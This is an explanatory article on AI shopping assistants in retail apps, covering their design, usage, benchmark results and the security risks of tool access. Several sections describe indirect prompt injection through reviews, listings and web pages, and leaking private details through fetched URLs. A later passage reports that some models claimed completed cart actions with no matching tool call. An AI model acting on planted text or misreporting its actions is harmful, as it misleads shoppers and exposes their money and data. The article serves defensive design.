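# AI shopping assistants in retail apps and the security trade-offs of giving them tools

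## What shopping assistants in retail apps do, and who uses them

A shopping assistant is a program, run on a language model, that a retailer offers its customers, usually inside its phone app. Customers write or speak to it in ordinary sentences. It compares products and answers questions about them, and at the largest retailers it now also fills carts, changes deliveries and places orders. Retailers began releasing these assistants in 2023 and 2024, and Amazon alone now reports hundreds of millions of users for its assistant.

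Shopping assistants read text that strangers wrote and can act on a customer's account, which creates a security problem that older retail software mostly did not have. A retailer can limit the harm by restricting what the assistant reads or does, but most restrictions remove some of the convenience that attracted customers.

### The parts of an exchange

Suppose a shopper wants an espresso machine. In Amazon's app, the shopper can type "Breville Barista Express vs. Pro", a sample question from Amazon's guide to the assistant, into the main search bar. The assistant compares the two machines. When the shopper asks which one is easier to clean, it gives a short answer that draws on what earlier buyers wrote. The shopper then asks for the Pro, the assistant adds it to the cart, and the shopper checks out with a tap.

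The assistant's replies are written by a language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever text it receives. The continuation may be an answer for the shopper or a request for other software to do something. Amazon uses several models for this, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, its own Nova and a custom model for its store.

A language model cannot access a catalogue or a cart by itself. Ordinary software called an orchestrator connects it to the rest of the retailer's systems. The orchestrator passes the shopper's message to the model, runs the tool calls the model generates, and returns the results so that the model can continue. The last two steps can repeat several times for a single question.

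Tools are the functions that the orchestrator can run for the model. They belong either to the web or to the backend, the retailer's servers and databases, which the app reaches over the internet. Product search is a read tool because it only fetches information. Putting the Pro in the cart or editing an order or address takes a write tool, which changes something.

Much of what the model read before it answered was outside text, meaning text from someone other than Amazon or the shopper. Sellers write many of the listings on a marketplace. Amazon's assistant also draws on customer reviews, other customers' questions and answers, and web pages, including those of publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*.

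Outside text, such as a customer review, can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A person can also type such text directly into the chat box. When it arrives through outside text, the injection is indirect, and the shopper whose question caused the model to read it may never learn that anything happened. Models are vulnerable because they receive the retailer's instructions, the shopper's question and a stranger's review all as text, and have no fully reliable way to separate commands from material to read. A keyword search engine does not have this weakness because it only indexes the words of an instruction in a review.

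A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can feed input to it or extract data from it. In the espresso exchange, the attack surface includes the chat box, every review and listing the model might read, the connection between the phone and the backend, and the tools themselves.

### From answering questions to placing orders

Flipkart, the Indian retailer in which Walmart holds a majority stake, introduced an early assistant called Flippi in 2023. Amazon launched Rufus in February 2024, initially to answer questions about products. During 2025, Amazon enabled Rufus to remember each customer's shopping, add past purchases to the cart, and buy items automatically for members of Prime, its paid membership programme. A member sets a price for an item, and Rufus checks the price regularly. When it falls to that price or lower, Rufus orders the item using the member's default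 card and address and notifies the member, who then has 24 hours to cancel for free.

On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus into Alexa+, the generative version of its voice assistant, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported. The combined assistant is called Alexa for Shopping. Any US customer with an account can use it without a Prime membership or an Echo, Amazon's home speaker. What a customer says to an Echo now informs answers in the shopping app, and Amazon says information also flows the other way, so the assistant's context extends well beyond the current chat. By the end of October 2026 the assistant could carry out more than 100 everyday actions on an account, such as skipping a subscription delivery, editing a gift registry or updating delivery instructions.

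Walmart released its assistant, Sparky, in the first week of June 2025. Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) describes a button in the app that helps customers find items, summarizes reviews and compares options. Walmart had promised automatic reordering and service booking but not yet released them. A month later, Fortune (2025) also described Sparky as answering questions and making suggestions, and reported that Walmart planned for it to assemble a customer's weekly essentials and order them once the customer approved. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Sparky could fill a cart from a photograph of a handwritten list, or write a recipe and add the ingredients to the cart. Walmart was also extending it to Mexico and Canada, with Spanish and French.

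Shopping assistants in China moved faster to placing orders. Alibaba (2026) added an assistant built on its Qwen language model to Taobao, its main shopping app, on 11 May 2026, two days before Amazon's relaunch. The assistant compares products and works out which coupons to combine at checkout. Shoppers can also set a target price for an item from a preferred seller, and the assistant orders it automatically if the price reaches the target within 30 days. On the same day, Alibaba connected its separate Qwen app, a general assistant, to the whole Taobao and Tmall catalogue of more than 4 billion products.

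Competitors had their own assistants by Double Eleven, the November sales festival. 张 and 阳 (2026) report in *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”*, written for the news agency Xinhua, that JD.com put its assistant Dongdong into full service and the video app Douyin built the chatbot Doubao into its shop.

In Europe, the Berlin fashion retailer Zalando has an assistant that has so far stayed closer to giving advice. The first version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which often gave results too generic to be useful when customers asked for seasonal outfits or clothes for an event. According to OpenAI, the two companies replaced the model and tested the parts of the assistant separately. Zalando also needed the assistant to work in more than 20 languages, so any safety check on the text has to work in those languages too.

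### How many people use them

Amazon publishes the largest user numbers. In autumn 2025 it reported that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year, and it later put the 2025 total at over 300 million. By October 2026 the count for the preceding twelve months had passed 400 million, and interactions were up 570% on the year before (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*).

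A yearly user count includes both the customer who asked one question in March and the one who asks every day. The count also depends on where the retailer places the assistant. Since May 2026, a customer who types a question into Amazon's ordinary search bar can get an answer from the assistant without opening a chat, so part of the growth may come from people who did not set out to use an assistant. The number of interactions is more informative. It grew to nearly seven times its earlier level, while the number of users grew by well under a factor of two. If Amazon's way of counting stayed the same, the average user turned to the assistant several times as often.

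Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told analysts on a call in November 2026 that US use of its assistant, Sparky, had more than doubled in a year, according to 格隆汇's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Walmart does not report a total for Sparky's use.

Zalando's assistant had six million users in all of 2025 and ten million in the first quarter of 2026, according to co-chief executive David Schröder in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Shoptalk Europe 2026* (2026). Zalando (2026) has 62 million active customers in 29 markets. Schröder also said that customers ask three to five questions in a row and describe the occasion and their preferences as they go. A conversation about what to wear to a funeral or during a pregnancy reveals much more about a customer than a three-word search query does, and the retailer has to protect that information.

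Alibaba reported in August 2026 that 250 million people had tried AI shopping through its Qwen app. 象先志 (2026), in *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, points out that this is a running total of first tries, and that the public figures do not show how many of those people came back to buy again. The column also reports that when Qwen gave away up to 3 billion yuan in free orders at the Spring Festival, the app's daily users rose from about 7 million to a peak of more than 73 million, then fell to 32 million by 23 February. That was less than half the peak but still far above the level before the giveaway.

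Many of these shoppers do not fully trust what they read. In a survey reported by Digital Commerce 360, 35.4% of respondents trusted AI shopping recommendations completely or mostly, and 22.2% did not trust them at all. The survey also found that 16.5% worried the technology would push products the retailer wanted to sell. Sellers and strangers who write outside text have their own motives too, and shoppers have a harder time telling whose interests shaped a fluent summary than they would if they read the reviews one by one.

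### Whether the assistants sell more

Amazon and Walmart both report that customers who use their assistants spend more. Amazon said in 2025 that customers who use Rufus on a shopping trip are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. In October 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not. Walmart reported in February 2026 that order values were about 35% higher among Sparky users than among other customers, according to Modern Retail's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (2026). By November it was reporting that Sparky users' baskets were 40% larger.

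This comparison does not show that Sparky caused the larger baskets. It compares people who chose to open the assistant with people who did not, and the two groups probably differed to begin with. For example, someone who asks whether a blender crushes ice is often about to buy one. Some press coverage has still treated the result as cause and effect. Best (2026), in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, wrote that use of Sparky had led to the increase.

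A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose an app gets 1,000 visits. In 300 of them, the visitor has more or less decided to buy and does so half the time. In the other 700, the visitor is browsing and buys one time in ten. Suppose also that the assistant has no effect on whether anyone buys. If the decided buyers use it on half of their visits, because they have a last question to settle, and the browsers use it on a fifth of theirs, then 31% of visits with the assistant end in a purchase, compared with 18% of visits without it. Users of the assistant are about two-thirds more likely to buy, which is roughly Amazon's figure, even though the assistant caused none of the purchases.

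Basket size has the same problem. A family stocking up for the week has more use for a feature that turns a list into a cart than someone who needs a phone cable, and the family's order would have been larger anyway. If Sparky's first users were simply Walmart's keenest customers, the gap should have narrowed as more ordinary shoppers arrived, but it widened from 35% to 40%. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the gap would also widen if people shifted from asking Sparky single questions to using it for whole grocery orders.

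Retailers can test whether an assistant increases sales by hiding it from a random share of customers for some weeks and comparing what the two groups spend, counting everyone who had the button whether or not they pressed it. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy came closest to claiming such a result in 2025, when he said that Rufus was on track for over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. Incremental sales are sales that would not otherwise have happened, so the figure is only as reliable as Amazon's estimate of what the same people would have bought without Rufus.

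Shopping assistants probably increase sales, since they shorten the way to the checkout. It is less certain how much they add, and whether that covers the cost of running the models. People in the Chinese industry told 张 and 阳 that they need more time to see how the cost of model calls compares with the orders they bring in.

### What each added tool gives a misled assistant

Retailers are adding tools before that question has been answered. Each tool saves the shopper some work but also increases what the assistant can do wrong if it is misled.

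In the espresso machine example, suppose one of the reviews contained an instruction and the model followed it. If the assistant can only search for products, it can recommend the wrong machine. The shopper loses some money or patience, but still has to open the product page, look at it and pay. With a cart tool, the assistant can put the wrong machine straight into the cart. The shopper will probably notice it if it is the only item, but may well miss a substitution among forty groceries that the assistant assembled from a photograph of a list. Automatic buying removes the checkout, so the shopper's only remaining protection is the notice afterwards and the time allowed for cancelling. A tool that edits delivery instructions adds a different kind of harm, because a correct order can be sent to someone else.

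The number of users also affects the risk. The model can read the same review each time anyone asks about a popular product, so one piece of hostile text may mislead many more shoppers than a dishonest clerk at a single counter before the retailer finds it.

Taking a tool away from an assistant removes the risk that came with it, but the shopper then has to do the task. Requiring approval before each action removes some of the risk and leaves the shopper some of the work. Walmart, for example, plans a weekly order that the shopper only has to approve. Approving with one tap takes almost no effort, but it also involves very little checking unless the screen clearly shows what is in the order, what it costs and where it will go.

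## From a shopper's question to a product list or comparison

Before an assistant can fill a cart, it has to work out what the shopper wants and find products that match. Retailers divide this work between ordinary software and the language model in different ways. Under fixed routing, software sorts each message into a category and runs the steps that engineers wrote for that category. In a tool loop, the model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. The choice affects the speed and cost of each answer, the range of questions the assistant can handle, and how much a hostile product review can change the assistant's behavior.

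### One query through Flipkart's assistant

*Flippi* (Rajasekar, Tangarajan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Flipkart's engineers, gives an unusually complete account of fixed routing. It describes every step between a customer's message and the assistant's reply.

In one sample conversation, a shopper types "oppo mobile". Flippi lists three Oppo phones and asks about the budget, and the shopper answers "15,000". After seeing a second list, the shopper writes only "Motorola mobile". A search for those two words alone would ignore the budget, so Flippi sends the new message and the whole conversation to a language model, which rewrites them as a self-contained query, "Motorola mobile within 15,000". The same step replaces a phrase such as "second product" with the name of the second product listed.

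A small classifier then sorts the rewritten query into one of eight intents:

- searching for products
- asking about one product
- comparing products
- asking about offers
- getting help with an existing order
- asking how the shop works, for example how to return something
- small talk and general questions, such as what an OLED display is
- anything unrelated to shopping

The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact language model that Flipkart trained to output a category. Larger models of the same family scored around 95% in Flipkart's tests, no better than DistilBERT, which was fast enough for the shop's heavy traffic.

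When a shopper types "Motorola mobile within 15,000", Flippi treats it as a search. It identifies the relevant section of the store, tidies the wording and calls Flipkart's existing search service. The service returns up to 24 products, and the app shows some of them, for instance eight, with a button for the rest. A language model adds a follow-up question with suggested answers to narrow the choice. Flipkart tries to limit these answers to features its stock has, but the model still sometimes suggests a premium brand to someone with a small budget.

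If the shopper now asks which phone has the better camera, Flippi handles the query as a comparison. Few people type a name like "OPPO A78 5G (Glowing Black)" in full, so another model call works out the complete product names from the list the shopper last saw. Flippi fetches the details of each phone and keeps the 20 features most relevant to the question. It selects them with a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, so a question about cameras should rank lens details above weight. A language model then writes a summary of the pros and cons and a one-sentence verdict.

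Flippi handles questions about a single product in a similar way. When the 20 chosen specifications do not contain the answer, it shows the shopper the customer reviews and seller FAQs closest to the question. For a problem with an existing order, it directs the shopper to Flipkart's customer support.

### How well the steps work together

Rajasekar and colleagues tested the steps separately, some with human raters and some with GPT-4 as the judge.

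| Step | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the message | Correct query (human raters) | 92.3% |
| Resolving "second product" | Correct product (human raters) | 95.2% |
| Sorting by intent | Correct intent | 97.3% |
| Extracting product names | Good output (human raters) | 90.2% |
| Summarizing a product | Accurate facts (human raters) | 88.5% |
| Comparing products | Correct comparison (GPT-4) | 89.4% |
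| Giving a verdict | Correct verdict (GPT-4) | 88.2% |

A comparison requires several of these steps to succeed. If errors at each step were independent, the rewriting, sorting, product names and verdict would all be right about 71% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a confusing conversation tends to cause several errors at once.

The classifier almost always recognizes searches and order problems, which raises its overall score considerably. It does much worse on comparisons. For every 100 genuine comparison requests, it catches about 95, but it also treats about 73 other messages as comparisons, so those shoppers get the wrong kind of answer.

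The rewriting step also became less accurate as conversations went on, falling from 98.7% on a shopper's first message to 84.0% on the fifth. Only about one in nine of the 4,000 test sessions reached a fifth message, but shoppers who use an assistant for advice may well send that many, as some of Zalando's do.

In production, Flippi had 1.3 million monthly users who asked it at least one question, and 68% of ratings were a thumbs-up. Its "last touch" conversion rate, which normally counts only purchases made straight after using an assistant, was about 1%. Flipkart had shown Flippi to all its users during a major sale, then cut some of its placements to about 15% of their earlier reach. The company ran controlled experiments, but the paper does not give the sales difference between customers with and without Flippi.

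An extra step to interpret the shopper's words can also make an assistant slower and slightly worse. In *Iterating Toward Better Search*, Duraj, Yetukuri and colleagues (2026) at eBay compared two versions of an assistant on 2,011 simulated buyers, using eBay's live search. One version made a separate model call after every message to extract what the buyer wanted. The other kept recent messages unchanged and condensed them into keywords once there were more than six. The simpler version was 35% faster per query and scored 0.01 to 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale. Duraj and colleagues think the extraction call sometimes misread a buyer or dropped a detail. Both versions still used classifiers and query rewriting, so the result doesn't weaken the case for fixed routing.

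### Letting the model choose the tools

Fixed routing handles the kinds of question its designers expected. A shopper might instead want a cabin bag that fits a particular airline's limits and that buyers say survives rough handling. To answer, the assistant has to search, check each bag's dimensions, read the reviews and perhaps search again. None of Flippi's eight routes combines those steps, but a tool loop can. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the orchestrator behind such a loop a harness.

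*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), from the online marketplace Shopee, tested how well seven models could find a suitable product on their own. For each product, a model had ten tools and up to 100 calls. The tools could search and filter a catalogue, open product details and reviews, read the shopper's profile or ask the shopper a question. Some requirements were in the request and some in the profile, and the model could learn the rest only by asking. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.1% of tasks correct.

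Opus searched a lot and rarely asked the shopper anything, while GPT-5.4 asked a question almost immediately in every task. Developers did not have to program either strategy, but the retailer cannot easily predict what such an assistant will cost to run. Opus needed 16 calls or fewer in half of the tasks but averaged 34 because some tasks ran very long. It failed to finish about 15% of the tasks.

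Making more tool calls does not guarantee a better result. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, tested eight smaller models that anyone can download and run, with another model playing the customer. The least active model made about 15 calls per conversation and most often ran out of time before the cart was complete. The most active made 44 and found more of the items the customer wanted than any other model, but it also added unwanted ones.

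Each additional call takes time and computing power. *QueryAgent-R1* (2026) describes a small agent that suggests search terms on a shopping site. One graphics processor handled about ten requests a second, so the operators gave the agent only 1% of live traffic. Nearly all requests finished within two seconds, but the homepage had to respond in less than a tenth of a second. The operators hid the delay by starting the agent when a shopper opened a product page, since most shoppers stayed there for five to ten seconds before going back. A chat assistant has less opportunity to start early because it has to wait for the shopper's question.

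Many models can also generate reasoning before they answer, which takes longer but can greatly improve the results. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues at JD.com, 2026) asked models to assemble a basket of matching items within a budget, using the best combination of coupons. GPT-5.5 completed 61.2% of the tasks with reasoning and 14.4% without it. Most of the drop came from coupons, where the model found the best combination 94% of the time with reasoning and 39% without it.

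A retailer can also have ordinary software control part of a flexible conversation. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), also from JD.com, describes an assistant that keeps an explicit record of the shopper's current requirements. Software uses the record to determine when to ask a question, search, compare or recommend, and other checks catch recommendations based on outdated requirements. The assistant succeeded in 82% of simulated shopping sessions, compared with 71% for the best system without these controls. The comparison systems ran on older models such as GPT-5, so the gain may be smaller with current ones.

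### Amazon's router over several models

Amazon combines the two designs. It first ran Rufus on a language model it had trained for shopping, because most existing models did badly on its shopping tests and others were too slow and expensive. According to a 2024 engineering post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, Rufus began answering in under a second. But each new round of training could take weeks or months, while other companies kept releasing better models. Amazon therefore moved to a mix of models on Bedrock, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers models from several companies through one interface.

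A router now picks a model for each question. In a November 2025 post, Amazon's engineers say that a small, fast model can answer a question about a drill's wattage, while planning a camping trip calls for a larger model that can reason at length and search the web. Amazon uses the same approach in Alexa+ to balance accuracy against speed.

The engineers also divide the job of finding information between conventional software and the model. When a customer asks about past orders, the software can put the order history into the model's first input, which saves a model call and makes the result more predictable. For less predictable questions, the model can call tools to look up any remaining information. It can request several lookups at once, which shortens the wait. Automatic buying is divided in a similar way. The model can create the purchase request, but conventional software watches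 the price and places the order.

Amazon answers questions about products and trends using retrieval-augmented generation, which means the system first fetches relevant documents and the model then answers from them. The sources include *The New York Times* and *USA Today*. Amazon's engineers say web sources significantly reduced faulty answers, but give no figures. The articles also add to the outside text the model reads.

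Routing can also change which products a shopper is shown, because different models recommend different things. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, and the average price of the chosen rooms ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. Some weaker models kept choosing whichever hotel was in a certain position on the list, so whoever controls the order of the list could steer them. The study tested hotels, not groceries, but if a shop switches between models, two customers with similar questions might get cheaper or more expensive suggestions because the router sent them to different models.

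### Assistants that other retailers can buy

Retailers without Amazon's engineering staff can buy much of this system. In May 2026 AWS began offering the Agentic Shopping Assistant, a package of starter code, a recommended design and help from its specialists. HomePage News' *Amazon Pitches ‘Alexa for Shopping’ to Other Retailers* (2026) describes it as an alternative to outside services such as ChatGPT. The retailer adds its own catalogue, business rules and tone of voice.

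Amazon says a retailer can deploy the package in about 60 days. The fashion brand Kate Spade used it to build a gift adviser that opened to customers in April 2026 and runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Testing alone took about two and a half months, so 60 days looks optimistic for a retailer that wants to test as carefully. Amazon also advertises that shopping sessions that include a conversation lead to a purchase 3.5 times as often as keyword searches. As with the basket sizes that Amazon and Walmart report, part of that gap probably reflects which shoppers choose to start a conversation.

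A ready-made package saves a retailer from building the orchestrator and the connections to the models, but the retailer still has to choose which tools to connect. A weakness in the package's starter code could reach every shop that copied it.

### What hostile text can influence under each design

Flippi's summaries draw on customer reviews, so a hostile review could make a summary misleading. It could not make Flippi start a new search while writing that summary, because the software has already fixed the next step. In a tool loop, the model reads the same review as a tool result just before choosing what to do next, so the review can influence which tool the model calls, what input it passes and how long it continues. The consequences are more serious if the assistant also has write tools.

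An attacker could still manipulate fixed routing. Flippi's rewriting step reads the whole conversation, including sellers' product names and earlier answers based on reviews. Text planted in those names or reviews could distort the rewritten query and send it down the wrong route. The attacker would still be limited to the eight routes, and none of those that Rajasekar and colleagues describe changes an order. This conclusion is based only on the design, because they measured accuracy and did not test attacks.

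Fixed routes are also easier to test. Engineers can examine eight routes one at a time. A model with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, before counting the inputs it could pass to each tool, so testers can only sample them.

Amazon supplies order history in advance to save calls and avoid errors, but this also removes a decision that hostile text might have influenced. A retailer can do the same for any common question whose answer always comes from the same place, and keep the tool loop for questions that need it. The shopper loses little, because looking up a delivery date does not require an improvised plan.

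### How often the answers are wrong

Most wrong answers have nothing to do with an attacker. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Douyin's owner ByteDance, tested whether models could find products on the open web that met many requirements at once. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored only 17.76% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.82%. Both models are now out of date. Newer tests use different tasks, so their higher scores do not show exactly how much the technology has improved.

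*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most recent results. It gave ten models 169 cases based on real shopping conversations, along with catalogue records of products they could recommend. Experts wrote separate criteria for each case. Some covered the basics, such as respecting the shopper's limits and not treating guesses as facts. Others rewarded especially useful advice, such as a clear comparison or a sensible order of priorities. GPT-6.1 Sol met 95.9% of the basic criteria but only 29.6% of those for especially useful advice. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on especially useful advice, with 39.8%.

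Unsupported claims about a product caused 31% of the failures on the basic criteria. Another 22% came from unjustified promises that a product would suit the shopper, such as recommending a "water-resistant" jacket for a week of heavy rain. Better search would not have prevented these errors, because the models already had the product records.

Invented prices are easier for a retailer to prevent. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) covers a Product.ai study of general chatbots, in which 85% of 913 price answers matched the current listed price. Wrong answers were typically off by $300. A retailer's own assistant can look up the price in the catalogue. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's test, models with such access got only 1% to 5% of their statements about prices, stock and cart contents wrong. The tests differ too much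 for a direct comparison, but access to the catalogue very likely helps. A retailer can also have ordinary software display the price next to the product, so that the model never has to write it.

Software cannot check product descriptions as easily. In the same test, between 5% and 25% of the models' claims about product features lacked support in the catalogue. Depending on the model, 5% to 16% of claims about completed actions had no matching tool call, so a shopper could read that an item was in the cart when it was not. The orchestrator records every tool call, so it can catch this error by checking the message against the record before the shopper sees the message.

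Assistants still often miss requirements, especially those the shopper only implies. In Du and colleagues' test, average accuracy fell from 51.8% for requests with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% for those with three or more. Assistants also have trouble when shoppers change their minds. Yang and colleagues found models much better at asking clarifying questions than at updating a requirement the shopper had revised. When a CARTBench conversation moved to a different shopping task, almost a quarter of replies mixed up details such as who the product was for or when it was needed.

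In 2,011 simulated conversations at eBay, 0.7% failed on every measure, but the rate was 5.3% among impatient buyers who wanted one exact product. Duraj and colleagues looked for patterns in the bad conversations and made three changes within a working day. The number of conversations with low scores on every measure then fell from 65 to 25.

Many of these scores depend on another language model as the judge. Duraj and colleagues gave two leading models the same grading instructions, and the models' scores differed by at least two points out of five in 30% of conversations. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by having an expert review the judge's decisions.

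Tests with real shoppers avoid some of the uncertainty. A Taobao assistant answers more than 100,000 queries a day, and its developers trained it further with a model that grades shopping advice. In a 14-day trial reported in *E-GenRM* (2026), the share of satisfied users rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the slowest responses became about 18% faster. Such a small gain in satisfaction would be hard to detect in a simulation whose judges disagree so often.

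## What the assistant can read, change and buy

A mistake does the shopper little harm when the assistant can only give advice. In *ShoppingBench*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find four pet supplements for at most 2,601 Philippine pesos, using a voucher that only worked if everything came from one shop. The model chose one product from a second shop, so the voucher did not apply and the basket cost 2,724.72 pesos, not the 2,332.72 the model quoted. The test has no tool for buying, so a real shopper would have discovered the error at checkout. An assistant that could pay would have spent 392 pesos more than it quoted.

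The table lists the main kinds of tool, roughly in order of how much harm a misled assistant could do with them. Hostile text, a vague request or a bad search result can all mislead an assistant.

| What the tool does | Likely harm if the assistant is misled | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the catalogue | Poor advice | Usually, by ignoring the advice |
| Reads orders, preferences and memory | Exposure of private details | No, once the details have left the retailer |
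| Fetches web pages | Hostile text comes in, private details go out | No, for details that have gone out |
| Changes carts and lists | Unwanted or substituted items | Yes, until someone pays |
| Changes orders, subscriptions and deliveries | Late, missing or misdirected goods | Often, until the parcel ships |
| Issues refunds or discounts | The retailer loses money | Sometimes, until the customer spends it |
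| Buys | The shopper pays for something unwanted | Usually, by cancelling or returning it |
| Runs code | Damage to any system the code can reach | Only in part |

The order depends on the shop and on which tools it combines. It also does not match how easily people can repair the damage. For example, shoppers can empty a cart in seconds but cannot take back a leaked address.

### What a tool looks like to the model

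The orchestrator gives the model a definition of each available tool, which contains a name, a short description and a list of arguments. Arguments are the values the model has to supply. To search for sandals, for example, the model writes the name of the search tool and the search words.

ShoppingBench gives the model six tools, which search a catalogue of about 2.5 million products, show product details, calculate discounts against a budget, search the web, recommend products and end the conversation. The model can limit a product search to one shop, a price range or items in a flash sale. None of the tools changes a cart or an account.

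The public test tau-bench gives models much more power. It simulates customer service, and *CAST* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, counts 15 tools in its retail part, seven of them write tools. These seven can:

- cancel an order
- change the items in an order
- change how the customer pays for it
- change where it goes
- change the customer's saved address
- arrange a return
- arrange an exchange

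The tool that redirects an order takes the order number and the new address, but it has no field for whether the customer asked for the change. The test's written policy requires the model to describe each change and wait for a "yes", but a misled model could skip that step.

OneStock's *edit_order_delivery_address*, a documentation page for retailers, describes a commercial version of the same tool. Its instructions to the model include appropriate reasons for a change, such as a wrong postcode or a customer having moved. Before making the change, the model should check the new address with a second tool and then confirm it with the customer. These steps help a model that is working properly, but they stop a misled model only if the software behind the tool checks that it followed them.

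Models also make mistakes with write tools when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best published score on tau-bench's retail tasks, 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026). At that score, the model failed about one task in twelve. Newer models may do better, but a failed task can mean a wrong return or a cancelled order.

### Reading the catalogue

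Catalogue tools let a shopper compare products without opening each product's page. Amazon's assistant can show how a product's price has changed over the past year, which helps shoppers judge whether a sale price is a real discount. A misled assistant could recommend the wrong product or leave out the best one, but the shopper still decides whether to buy.

An assistant with only a catalogue tool can still give bad advice that causes harm no refund can repair. One of the sample questions in Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*, a help page for the voice assistant, is whether a food contains peanuts. If the assistant wrongly answers no, a shopper with an allergy could become seriously ill.

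### Reading orders, preferences and memory

With account tools, an assistant can answer questions that the catalogue doesn't cover, such as when the shopper last bought AA batteries or the status of a refund. Amazon's assistant also remembers what shoppers tell it. Amazon's example is a customer with sons aged five and eight, a golden retriever that sheds and a preference for organic food.

Shared memory can save the shopper a lot of explanation. In another of Amazon's examples, a shopper types a dishwasher's error code into the app without naming the machine. The assistant can identify the model because the shopper once asked an Echo Show about detergent for it. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, this memory covers conversations on the shopping site and app, Echo devices, Fire tablets and Fire TV. In 2025 the company also planned to include activity on Kindle, Prime Video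 and Audible.

An assistant's memory of a shopper can reveal children's ages, a health condition or a family's religion. When a tool fetches these details, they enter the model's input alongside any reviews or web pages from the same conversation. Text in those reviews or pages could mislead the model into using the details in ways the shopper never intended.

Account tools can also return more data than the question requires. OneStock's *Supported tools* describes an order lookup that returns the items, parcels, pickup information and delivery address together. A shopper who asks when a parcel will arrive needs only a date, but the model would also receive the address.

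The assistant does little harm by showing those details only to the account's owner. They can leak if it can also send text elsewhere, such as through a web request or a list that other people can see. Shoppers can review past conversations with Amazon's assistant and correct what it remembers, but neither step removes copies that other people already have. Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want the company to use it for the purposes in its privacy notice. Shoppers who follow that advice get less personalized recommendations.

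Shoppers can also add to the assistant's memory by talking to it, so memory is a write tool too. A false entry could affect recommendations on every device until the shopper noticed it. Memory errors could range from a nuisance, such as a wrong favourite brand, to a danger, such as a deleted allergy.

Since September 2026, Amazon's assistant has also been able to check whether a suspicious message came from Amazon. The shopper describes the message, and the assistant compares it with records of billions of messages the company has sent, according to Digital Commerce 360. The assistant can answer that the message is from Amazon, that it appears not to be, or that the assistant cannot tell. Amazon receives about 360,000 such questions a year, so the tool is useful. But if the assistant confirmed a fraudulent message as genuine, the shopper might hand over a password or money outside the shop.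 Amazon says the assistant confirms a message only when it is completely certain. That should make false reassurance rare, but it probably also leaves more genuine messages unconfirmed.

### Fetching web pages

Amazon's assistant uses information from outside Amazon's own catalogue. It can watch the web for a new board game or a tour announcement and notify the shopper. It also searches other shops for products that Amazon does not sell.

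Wang and colleagues measured how much web search helped with shopping tasks that required outside knowledge, such as finding a textbook on the subject that a Japanese mathematician had studied at university. Without web search, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 62% to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 39.3% to 19.3%. Newer models probably know more of these facts from training, but they still need web search for information newer than their training data, such as upcoming release dates.

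A tool that fetches web pages can bring hidden instructions into the conversation. It can also send information out, because every request includes the address of the page being fetched. A model following hidden instructions could put a private detail in that request, and whoever runs the receiving server could record it. The tool would still be a read tool by the usual definition, because it changes nothing in the shop.

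An assistant with access to both the shopper's account and the open web is riskier than one with either alone. A retailer can reduce the risk by letting the assistant read only selected sites, but it will then miss answers found only elsewhere, such as on a small shop's site or a specialist forum.

### Changing carts and lists

Walmart (2025) announced in October 2025 that Sparky could list everything needed for a party. A year later, Sparky could also fill the cart. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Walmart's own example, in which Sparky turned a photographed list into nine items costing $64.21. Sparky used the shopper's purchase history and usual store, and reported that the shopper's usual rubbish bags were out of stock. It recommended products for items the shopper had never bought.

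The shopper saves nine searches and can remove any item before paying, but may not recognize a bad choice. Someone who wrote "paper plates" had no particular brand or price in mind, so the $16.99 set of plates and napkins in Walmart's example would not look wrong. If hostile text had made Sparky choose an overpriced set, the cart would look just as normal. Advertising causes a similar problem. Rijo notes that Walmart has not said whether any of Sparky's choices are paid placements. *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) reports that Amazon's assistant does include sponsored products.

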